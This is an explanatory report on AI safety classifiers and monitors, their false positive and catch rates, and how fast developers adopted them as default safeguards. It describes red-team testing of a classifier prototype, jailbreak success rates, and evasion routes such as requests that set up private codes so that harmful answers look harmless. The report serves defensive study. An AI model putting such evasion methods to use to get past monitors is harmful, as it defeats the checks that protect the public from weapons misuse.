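# Safety classifiers on AI inputs and outputs: how quickly they went from research to default safeguards, and why

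## What a safety classifier does and how its adoption is dated

A safety classifier scores an AI model's inputs or outputs for harm and triggers an action when the score rises above a set level. It is separate from the model it monitors, which is called the protected model. Many safety classifiers are themselves language models, usually smaller ones, trained to sort text instead of writing it. Their most prominent use is to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but companies also use them against harassment, sexual content and much else.

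*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a pair of safety classifiers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. At the time, Claude was still usually deployed without any, with the model's own training to refuse as the only barrier. By November 2026, at least three large developers were screening live traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they do it. This looks like unusually fast adoption for safety research, though that judgment depends partly on what counts as a safety classifier in use and partly on which dates one counts from.

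### The path of one request

Suppose a nursing student asks Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, how a bacterial toxin paralyses muscle. Before the model responds, an input classifier (one that reads only the user's side of the exchange) scores the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from autumn 2026, the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats, so text the student never typed can trigger a block.

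If the score stays low, the protected model begins to answer, and a second check monitors the answer as it is generated. In the design that Sharma and colleagues tested, this check was an output classifier, which reads only the model's side of the conversation. It updates its score at every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop the answer partway through. If the system instead held the answer back until a classifier had read all of it, users couldn't watch the reply arrive.

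An output classifier can miss a harmful answer if the request has set up private names for things, because the answer can look harmless by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Anthropic explained in its summary of the work that harmful output is easier to recognise beside its input.

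OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes detectors that read the internal states of its two larger GPT-5.6 models during higher-risk uses. When the internal states suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it resume. OpenAI also screens every conversation with a fast classifier that checks only whether the subject is a guarded one (biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity). A slower reasoning model judges the exchanges that the classifier passes on. By design, most users' conversations never reach the slower model.

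What happens after a flag is a separate decision, and companies use at least three answers:

- **Block.** The user gets no answer, or an answer that breaks off.
- **Fallback.** The system sends the request to a less capable model. At Anthropic the student's question, if flagged, would go to Claude Opus 5, with a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that replied.
- **Log.** The exchange goes ahead and the record goes to slower review. Anthropic's safeguards plan of 2025 pairs real-time classifiers that block with more powerful offline ones that search for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI also reviews accounts whose history crosses a risk threshold, and in serious cases bans them.

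A system can accidentally fail to act on what its classifier detects. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers to attack their prototype, and one report seemed to show a completely successful attack. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens.

### How a classifier differs from a trained refusal

Developers also train models to refuse some requests without a separate classifier. The same network then handles both refusing and answering, so a prompt that gets past the refusal also gets the answer. According to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind adds detectors because current training does not make refusals robust enough.

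In the best-known results, from Sharma and colleagues, 86% of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded against a Claude model that had only its trained refusals, and under 5% succeeded once input and output classifiers were in place. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model with no refusal training, so 86% is not a typical failure rate. On a sample of prompts from human attackers, about 14% succeeded with refusals alone and 0.5% with both classifiers. The gap is large in both comparisons, though Anthropic ran them on its own product.

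Refusals have since improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still kept its classifiers because it wants layers that fail on different requests. Suppose trained refusals and the classifier each miss one harmful request in twenty. If the misses are unrelated, one harmful request in 400 gets past both, but the figure stays at one in twenty if both layers miss the same requests. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their misses less related. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works, because the company's published results for the two layers come from different test sets.

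Because a classifier is separate from the model it protects, a company can also retrain the classifier without changing the model, or lift its restrictions for a particular customer. Anthropic's 2025 plan lets vetted users work with models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. OpenAI's access programmes for biologists and security researchers loosen some blocks but keep the monitoring and the bans on the most dangerous help.

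### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The decision rule is short. Kramár and colleagues write it out for their detector, which turns each input into a score s between 0 and 1. The detector flags the input if s > τ, where τ (the Greek letter tau) is the threshold. Two rates then describe how well any such rule works:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless exchanges that score above τ. Each of these is a false positive.
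- The **catch rate** is the share of harmful exchanges that score above τ. Engineers also call it recall, or the true positive rate. The harmful exchanges below τ are false negatives.

Lowering τ makes the classifier flag more exchanges, both harmful and harmless, so both rates go up. Raising it brings both down. With τ at 0, the classifier flags essentially every harmful exchange and nearly every harmless one, and with τ at 1 it flags nothing. Between those settings, catching more harmful exchanges means accepting more false positives.

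Developers choose the threshold in different ways, though the two methods described here both favour avoiding false positives on harmless use. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds with the highest catch rate within those limits. One limit was a rise of at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on ordinary benign text.

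Anthropic, by contrast, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the extra blocked requests as a safety margin, meaning requests that are very likely benign but close enough to dangerous ones that the company preferred to block them. Anthropic later made a similar choice about cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, opting for a wider margin and accepting that the classifiers would keep blocking some benign work.

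Better training can also reduce false positives, and unlike raising the threshold, it can do so without letting more harmful requests through. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden and allowed biology, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85% in its tests, and the company says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons). The update was meant to let through requests like the student's question about the toxin.

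Catch rates are harder to trust than false positive rates. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 monitoring catches 94.8% of its biology test cases and 80.6% of its cybersecurity test cases. The test sets are deliberately difficult, with many borderline examples, so these figures could understate performance on straightforward requests. They could also overstate performance against an attacker who uses a method missing from the tests. Nobody can directly measure the catch rate on live traffic, because most of the harmful exchanges that a classifier misses are never labeled.

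### Why rare harms make the false positive rate decisive

In this invented example, a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of those. The first two false positive rates in the table are roughly what Anthropic's researchers reported for two versions of their system. The third is the rate at which about half the flags would be correct.

| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Harmful exchanges flagged per day | Harmful share of all flags |
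|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 95 | about 1 in 400 |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | about 1 in 54 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | about half |

At 0.05% the classifier is right about 99.95% of harmless exchanges, and still about 98% of its flags are mistakes. The reason is the starting proportion. If p is the share of traffic that is harmful, c the catch rate and f the false positive rate, then

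harmful share of flags = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

With p at one in 100,000, pc is tiny whatever the catch rate, so the result depends almost entirely on f. Raising the catch rate to 100% would stop five more harmful exchanges a day, while cutting f from 0.38% to 0.05% would avoid wrongly flagging 33,000 harmless ones.

By the same arithmetic, if loosening the threshold from the lower rate to the higher one caught all five of the missing exchanges, it would add about 6,600 false positives for each exchange caught. A company might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, since annoying a few thousand users matters little by comparison. Anthropic defended the Fable 5 launch on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. For a milder harm, so many false positives would be unreasonable.

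Some kinds of harm are rarer than others. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. At that frequency, a classifier with the example's catch rate and a 0.05% false positive rate would be correct in about one of every seven flags. Serious attempts at weapons are presumably much rarer than harassment, though the companies do not publish a rate.

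The two Anthropic figures also measure different things. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the newer system flagged during a month of live traffic, including correct flags. Harmful queries are so rare that correct flags barely change this figure, so it closely approximates the false positive rate. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design, so the new design cannot alone account for the fall from 0.38%.

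The effect of a false positive depends on what the system does after a flag. A refusal leaves the student without an answer, a fallback gives the student a somewhat weaker one, and a log entry may go unnoticed. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first check used the least compute and flagged about 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 exchanges a day in the example. Those flags only sent the exchange to a better classifier, and about one in a hundred of them affected users.

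### Optional tools and default safeguards

A safety classifier can be widely available and still protect few people. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an open guard model, a safety classifier released for others to download and run. It reads the prompt and answer together and makes a new judgment at each token of the answer, much as the commercial systems do. But it is an optional tool, and it checks nothing until a developer adds it to a product.

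A default safeguard runs on ordinary traffic unless someone gets an exemption. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 and OpenAI's two-step screen for GPT-5.6 are both examples. Users have not chosen them and cannot turn them off in the settings.

Writers often blur the distinction between a classifier being available and being in standard use. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls classifiers that screen user prompts "standard deployment components" and cites OpenAI Moderation, NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard, all of which are optional for developers. The description may well be true of professional practice, but the paper is about the cost and accuracy of classifiers and does not count how many products use one.

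Default status can differ within one product. Anthropic checks Fable 5 requests by default everywhere, but only its apps switch flagged requests to an Opus model by default. App users can turn the switching off, in which case a flagged request stops. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves.

### Four dates for one adoption

Adoption lag is the time from a method's publication to its routine use in a product. Four dates mark the way:

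1. The method's authors publish it.
2. The authors' own organisation first uses it in production.
3. Another organisation first uses it.
4. It becomes a default safeguard.

These dates are less firm than they sound. The publication date, for example, depends on which paper counts as the first. Google now runs activation probes in Gemini, which are very small classifiers that read the protected model's internal states instead of its text. Kramár and colleagues trace the simplest kind of probe to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, and they trace the practice of putting a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more to 2001 work on image recognition. Adoption looks slow when measured from the underlying idea, but fast when measured from the first paper to apply that idea to chatbot misuse.

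The date of first production use is also ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without deciding what users saw. Production use could be dated from that trial or from the first answer the classifier blocked. The trial also preceded the paper, which appeared in January 2026. Kramár and colleagues likewise published after their findings had shaped a working deployment. When a company builds and tests a classifier before publishing, the lag from publication to deployment can be close to zero or negative, however long the internal work took.

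Setting the third date requires deciding whether two similar methods are the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both run a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first check looks for a topic, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. If these count as one method, the second company to use it adopted it. Otherwise, there may have been no adoption, and two teams may have separately built similar systems for the same problem.

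Any claim that a classifier is a default safeguard needs to specify the model, the subject and the route to the customer. The Fable 5 classifiers cover offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities and some work on building AI systems, while other safeguards handle other subjects. Anthropic's biology update reached its own apps and platform on August 6, 2026, with versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Its adoption could be dated to that first release or, by a stricter standard, to the last one.

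There are three competing explanations for how fast safety classifiers spread. The first is that little slowed their adoption, because a company can add a detector to a finished model, adjust it, and turn it off for trusted customers without retraining anything. The second is that outside pressure from safety policies, laws and the launch of more dangerous models left companies little choice. The third is that the spread only looks fast, because it is measured from late starting dates and because laboratories publish what they are already about to ship.

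## Moderation classifiers and open guard models, 2022 to 2026

Websites were running classifiers on readers' comments well before chatbots needed them. The most widely used was Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scored each comment a site sent it from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable remarks likely to make people leave a discussion. The New York Times and Vox Media were among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

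Hartmann and colleagues give several reasons for Perspective's uptake. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, eventually covered 18 languages, and had Google's reputation behind it. It also launched in the year that Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Later, researchers used it partly because other researchers did, which made their results comparable. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 61 used it to score the behaviour of language models and 29 used it to filter training text. Much of its early use in AI development was therefore to evaluate models and filter data, without a live chatbot involved.

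Later classifiers share some of Perspective's faults. Perspective scored each text without its context. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A site that kept the threshold it had chosen for the old scores would have ended up with a different filter.

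Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which says there is "less demand for a standalone tool" of this kind.

### OpenAI's classifier, step by step

In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, the language model it then sold to developers, and listed a free content filter among the safeguards that made wider access possible (OpenAI, 2021). The filter classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe and erred towards caution, according to a reply to Giada in *How does the content filter work?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI banned adult content from the service because its system could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones.

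By spring 2022, OpenAI had more specialised tools, including in-house classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, which it also used to clean training data (*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, 2022). *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how to build such a classifier. Most of the paper is about getting the right training examples, which was harder than designing the model.

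**Taxonomy.** The researchers first chose five broad categories to detect (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment). They added separate scores for the most severe forms of the first three, such as hateful content that calls for violence, for a total of eight scores per text. They also specified what is acceptable, such as sex education and quoting hate speech to comment on it.

People then labelled examples by these rules. Where the instructions were vague, labellers used their own judgment, and the inconsistent labels made it harder to train the model. The team therefore held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. If nearly every text is harmless, a labeller who marks everything as harmless will agree with an auditor almost all the time, so the auditors checked ten texts per category that labellers had marked as harmful and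 ten that the model had rated as probably harmful.

**Finding rare harms.** Only 0.017% of sampled prompts contained hateful threats, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about two on average. Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next. They combined random examples, texts that the classifier scored as likely violations, and texts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After people labelled each batch, the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

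In each round of the main experiment, the classifier scored 500,000 pieces of real traffic, and the team picked about 2,000 for labelling. Some kind of violation appeared in 3.4% of samples picked at random, against about 40% of those picked by active learning. Active learning also found 22 times as many hateful threats, roughly 13 per batch instead of fewer than one. Two of the method's three streams rely on the classifier's existing scores, so a kind of harm that it scores near zero will turn up only in the random stream.

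Where real examples were still too scarce, the team had GPT-3 write synthetic ones. They also used templates to correct mistakes, such as an early version confidently classifying the phrase "black women" as hateful. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551. This score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across all possible thresholds, what share of violations a classifier catches and what share of its flags are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1.

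For some categories, training on real traffic helped more than any of this. The basic classifier scored 0.063 on self-harm when trained on public data alone. Adding synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding a further 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.621. Outside researchers had no such traffic, so a university group could have followed every step of the method and still built a much worse classifier.

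Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective. Theirs was better at detecting hate on a test set labelled by OpenAI's rules (0.797 to 0.691), but Perspective scored higher on Jigsaw's set of toxic comments (0.977 to 0.930). Each did best on the test that matched its own definitions, so it is hard to say which was better. The same problem affects most comparisons other groups have published since.

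### The service and the paper came out together

OpenAI released the paper and the service on the same day, August 10, 2022. The paper's 2023 date is that of its conference version. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced the service as the Moderation endpoint, an address to which a developer's software can send text for scoring. The adoption lag was therefore zero at most, and negative if the 2021 filter counts as an earlier version of the service. The paper describes a system that OpenAI had built for its own traffic, so it would be misleading to treat the launch as a company quickly adopting an academic finding.

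The service was free, but at first only for text generated by OpenAI's own models. It also initially lacked a harassment category, which OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a replacement classifier built on GPT-4o that also accepts images, and named the writing assistant Grammarly and the voice company ElevenLabs as users. In a test of 40 languages, the new classifier's scores improved by 42% over the previous version. Only about 5% of the original classifier's training examples were not in English.

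The endpoint still only returns scores and doesn't block anything. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies. Developers can now request the scores along with a model's answer, but if the answer is streamed to the user word by word, the scores arrive only once it is complete. A developer who wants to stop a bad answer therefore has to hold it back until the scores arrive.

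According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company checks ChatGPT prompts, answers and uploads with automated tools, including an internal version of its moderation service, and typically warns the user or blocks the response when it finds a problem. Much the same technology is a default safeguard in ChatGPT and an optional tool in another product. The help page doesn't include a start date for the ChatGPT checks, so we can't use it to work out the time from publication to default use.

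### Llama Guard moves the policy into the prompt

Anyone who wanted different rules from OpenAI's had to train another classifier. In December 2023, researchers at Meta proposed a way around this in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). They objected that every moderation service of the time enforced a fixed policy and relied on small models, and that none distinguished between what a user asks and what an AI model answers, or could be downloaded and modified.

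Llama Guard is a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which Meta fine-tuned to act as a classifier. For every judgment it receives a prompt with four parts:

1. a list of forbidden categories, with a plain description of what each covers
2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI model's
3. the conversation
4. the required form of the verdict

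The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the categories that the text violates. The probability that the model gives to its first word also works as a score, so a developer can set a threshold instead of relying on the yes-or-no answer.

In an example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI model suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question safe and the answer unsafe, under criminal planning. When Llama Guard judges an answer, the request is also part of its input, so in that role it is an exchange classifier.

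Meta's own testers labelled a small data set of 13,997 prompts and responses under six categories. The researchers trained the model on three quarters of it and kept the rest for testing. To teach the model to follow the list of categories in its prompt rather than memorise what Meta considers harmful, they took harmful examples, deleted the violated category from the prompt, and changed the correct answer to "safe".

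Inan and colleagues reported these scores, again as areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favor Llama Guard because Meta wrote the rules behind them. Those rules included a category for illegal weapons, for example, which neither of the other services had. ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, is the fairest test because nobody had trained on it, and Llama Guard's lead there is modest.

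The evidence that policies can be swapped is also limited. Llama Guard scored 0.837 on OpenAI's test set with Meta's categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding a few examples per category raised the score to 0.872, slightly above OpenAI's own classifier. The gain of 0.01 from replacing the whole policy could mean that the two policies were already similar, or that the model made little use of the list and mostly applied what it had learned in training. All of these scores come from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

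### The family up to April 2025

Meta's later versions kept the format and covered more categories and languages. Llama Guard 3, which accompanied the Llama 3.1 models of 2024, covers 14 categories and eight languages, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. Thirteen of the categories come from MLCommons, an industry group that was trying to establish a standard list of hazards. The fourteenth covers attempts to abuse the tools a model uses to run code.

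Llama Guard 4 followed on April 29, 2025 (Hugging Face, 2025). It has 12 billion parameters and can judge text together with images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how developers can rewrite the categories and says that text accompanying images should be in English.

The published scores for these two versions are hard to compare. On Meta's English test of 2024, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of harmful responses and flagged 4% of harmless ones. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, gives Llama Guard 4 a catch rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% in English. It lists these as improvements of four and three percentage points over Llama Guard 3, which implies that the older version scored about 65% and 14% on the newer test. The classifier presumably hadn't changed, so the drop must come from different test examples and a different way of averaging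 the categories. A developer who had relied on the 2024 figures would have expected far fewer misses than occurred in the 2025 test.

On the same day, Meta released Prompt Guard 2, a narrower classifier that looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the AI model will read. It labels text only as benign or malicious and has no list of harmful subjects. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Llama Guard 4's size, and handles 512 tokens at a time, so longer texts must be split. It might well miss a plainly worded request for something dangerous, so a developer would probably want both kinds of classifier.

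### Other makers

Several organisations published their own guard models within three years of the first Llama Guard. The details below come mainly from *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), two papers that introduced rival models.

| Model | Maker and date | Main differences from Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Ai2, 2024 | Aimed at adversarial prompts; also detects whether the AI model refused; training data is public |
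| ShieldGemma | Google, 2024 | Built on Google's Gemma 2; categories fixed in training |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025 | Adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe; one version checks answers token by token |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | Takes the developer's own policy and reasons in several steps before giving a label |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Astroware AI, July 2026 | Checks prompts only; trained on synthetic examples from a written constitution |

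Some makers built directly on Meta's work. NVIDIA tuned a Llama 3.1 chat model on its own data to produce a classifier with 23 categories, described in *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. Starting from someone else's language model saves most of the expense, which helps explain how a fairly small company could build a classifier too.

Guard model developers disagree about how much flexibility a written policy gives. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that most guard models remain tied to the categories they were trained on, and that changing the rules properly means retraining. Of the major systems they surveyed, they exempt only gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and a research model called STAND-Guard, although their own comparison lists Llama Guard 4 as adjustable through its prompt. They trained their own model, CoPE, on data built around contradictory examples so that it would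 interpret the policy it was given instead of memorising one. They have a product to promote, but the small gain that Inan and colleagues got from swapping policies is consistent with their argument.

HaloGuard 1.0 shows how quickly constitutional classifiers spread beyond Anthropic, whose researchers introduced the method. Developers with no connection to Anthropic released it about a year and a half after Anthropic's paper, and they describe it as the first version with open weights. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts on the same topic and with much the same vocabulary, changing only the intent, so that the classifier could not succeed by looking for alarming words. The full dataset has about 1.26 million examples in 46 languages. HaloGuard 1.0 is only a partial copy of Anthropic's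 prototype because it does not check the model's answers.

### What a recent comparison found

*HaloGuard 1.0* also has the most recent broad comparison of these models, covering seven public test sets and including Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. It reports average F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct. The smaller HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 90.9 out of 100, ahead of all the non-HaloGuard models, including some more than 30 times its size. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 92.0. If these results hold up, careful training data now matters more than size, and a guard model that is cheap to run can still perform well.

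The comparison warrants caution, partly because the classifier's makers ran it themselves. They also reviewed its apparent misses and concluded that most were labelling errors in the test sets. They may be right, but they were judging their own work. OpenAI released one of the seven sets with its 2022 paper, and rankings on tests this old could partly reflect which makers tuned their models towards familiar kinds of question.

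Benchmark error rates are also hard to apply to a real service. The smaller HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, a 4.3% false positive rate would mean about 430,000 wrongly flagged exchanges, against about 5,000 at the rate Anthropic reported for its newer system. The comparison is unfair to HaloGuard, because test sets contain many harmless prompts written to look dangerous and ordinary traffic contains few. Because of that difference, a company can't judge from a good benchmark result whether it could leave the classifier on for everyone, and would have to run it on its own traffic to find out.

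### Who actually runs them

The release dates show that guard models multiplied quickly, but not how many products use one. Meta distributes Llama Guard as an optional download, separate from its open-weight chat models, so a company that downloads only a chat model doesn't get the classifier. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends checking all inputs and outputs, but leaves developers to set that up. Llama Guard 3 is on by default in Meta's reference implementations for Llama 3.1, which are sample systems for others to build on. A company that starts from one of these gets the classifier unless it removes it.

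Hosted versions of Llama Guard are some evidence of demand for it. Cloudflare (*llama-guard-3-8b*), NVIDIA (*llama-guard-4-12b*) and DeepInfra (*Llama-Guard-4-12B*) offer versions that developers can call without running the model themselves. NVIDIA's was available by May 2025, within about a month of the model's release, and DeepInfra lists a price of $0.18 per million tokens. These companies presumably expected customers, but adding a model to a catalogue takes little effort, and a listing stays up whether or not anyone uses it.

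Usage counters are a more direct measure, though they can overstate or understate use. On Replicate, another hosting company, the page for Meta's *llama-guard-4-12b* shows 76,900 runs. At its peak, Perspective handled that many requests in about 13 seconds. Replicate's count may miss much of Llama Guard 4's use, because a business with heavy traffic is more likely to run the model on its own machines, where no public counter would record it.

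Download counts also don't reliably show how many people a guard model protects. An unofficial copy of Llama Guard 4 on Hugging Face shows 209 downloads in a month, but that figure excludes downloads from Meta's own page. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because one download can protect a service with millions of users, while an automated test system can download the same file every night without protecting any.

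Named customers are better evidence that a classifier works in a real product. Besides Grammarly and ElevenLabs, OpenAI has named Inworld, which used the moderation service in 2022 to keep its virtual characters' speech suitable for their audiences. But these are only three companies, and OpenAI chose which to name.

Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions, for 2024 and received 110 responses, about half of them from large businesses. On average, respondents rated safety at around 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications, and they gave legal and regulatory reasons ahead of customer satisfaction. Their main requests included better guardrails, better safety tests and automated attack testing, which suggests many were unhappy with the tools then available. The survey is a poor guide to the industry as a whole,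 because organisations that join such a group probably care more about safety than most, and because Meta and IBM, which both publish guard models, led the working group behind it.

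## Constitutional classifiers and probes: from paper to production

The adoption of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers is much easier to date than that of open guard models, because outsiders can't tell how many products run an open guard model or when they started. Sharma and colleagues published the method on 31 January 2025, and Anthropic turned on a version by default for a commercial model, Claude Opus 4, 111 days later, on 22 May. OpenAI launched a comparable monitor that July, and Google was running activation probes in Gemini by early 2026. The designs changed a lot over this period, partly because the first prototype refused far too many requests for a commercial product.

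### Training a classifier from written rules

A constitutional classifier starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content categories. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed categories essential for keeping refusals down. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could easily learn to flag chemistry in general.

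The researchers turned these rules into training data in three steps:

1. **Generation.** A language model with no training to refuse wrote requests across all the categories, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals that slipped in.
2. **Augmentation.** They reworded the examples, translated them, or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, often several of these at once. The meaning stayed the same.
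3. **Automated attacks.** A model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and composed new ones, including long prompts and attacks spread over several turns.

Anthropic also added a large pool of harmless requests from contractors, not from customers' conversations. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier had owed some of its largest gains to labelled customer traffic. That approach would struggle with weapons because real attempts are too rare to collect. With synthetic data, Anthropic could cover a new kind of harm by writing new rules and generating another data set. Outsiders could do the same without customer traffic, which probably helped HaloGuard's developers copy the method.

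### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole request and predicts a verdict as its next token. Its training also covered requests in which the user tries to set up a private code for the answer.

The output classifier has a harder job, because it must judge answers that are still incomplete. The researchers added a small extra layer to a language model so that, at each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Take an answer with tokens t₁ to t_T and a label y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

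L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k)), summed over k = 1 to T.

L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The sum includes this penalty at every token, so the classifier has a lower loss if it recognises a harmful answer early. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and acts as a stabiliser.

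The simpler way to define p is to use each token's own score. The other is to use the highest score so far, which matches real use better because a service can't take back its decision to cut off an answer. But training on this running maximum can be unstable, because the model learns only from the highest-scoring token in each answer. Sharma and colleagues started with the individual scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

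### The prototype: hard to break, but unusable

The paper's best-known results come from two systems. Human testers attacked only the earlier one, a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons. Its classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 participated actively. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unrestricted model. The researchers estimate that testers spent over 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720.

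None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine had answers to more than six, but none had more than five when the researchers required the full detail of an unrestricted answer. Some of the partial successes were also weaker than they looked, because testers had often reworded a question until it was close to harmless or obtained very long answers that scored points for their length.

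To estimate what this would mean for a real attacker, Sharma and colleagues used a simple model in which making a weapon takes a series of steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the model as an illustration. Its assumption that the steps are independent is generous, because a universal jailbreak is dangerous for the very reason that success on one question tends to carry over to the rest.

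The larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It's not very surprising that a filter this strict stopped many attacks, and we can't tell from the testing how well a more permissive version would have resisted them.

### The version with the well-known figures

For the later system, the researchers fine-tuned classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, which reduced the cost. They greatly expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. They also wrote a different constitution, which covered only chemical weapons.

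This version cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in a test using attack methods the researchers had kept out of the training data. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to serve the model by 23.7%. Anthropic said in its announcement that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

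Part of this improvement probably comes from the narrower subject, so these figures don't show the prototype's robustness at a hundredth of its refusal rate. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, they measured a false positive rate of about 1.74%, more than four times 0.38%. That system resisted a sample of the testers' old prompts even better than the prototype had, but nobody had designed those prompts to defeat the new system.

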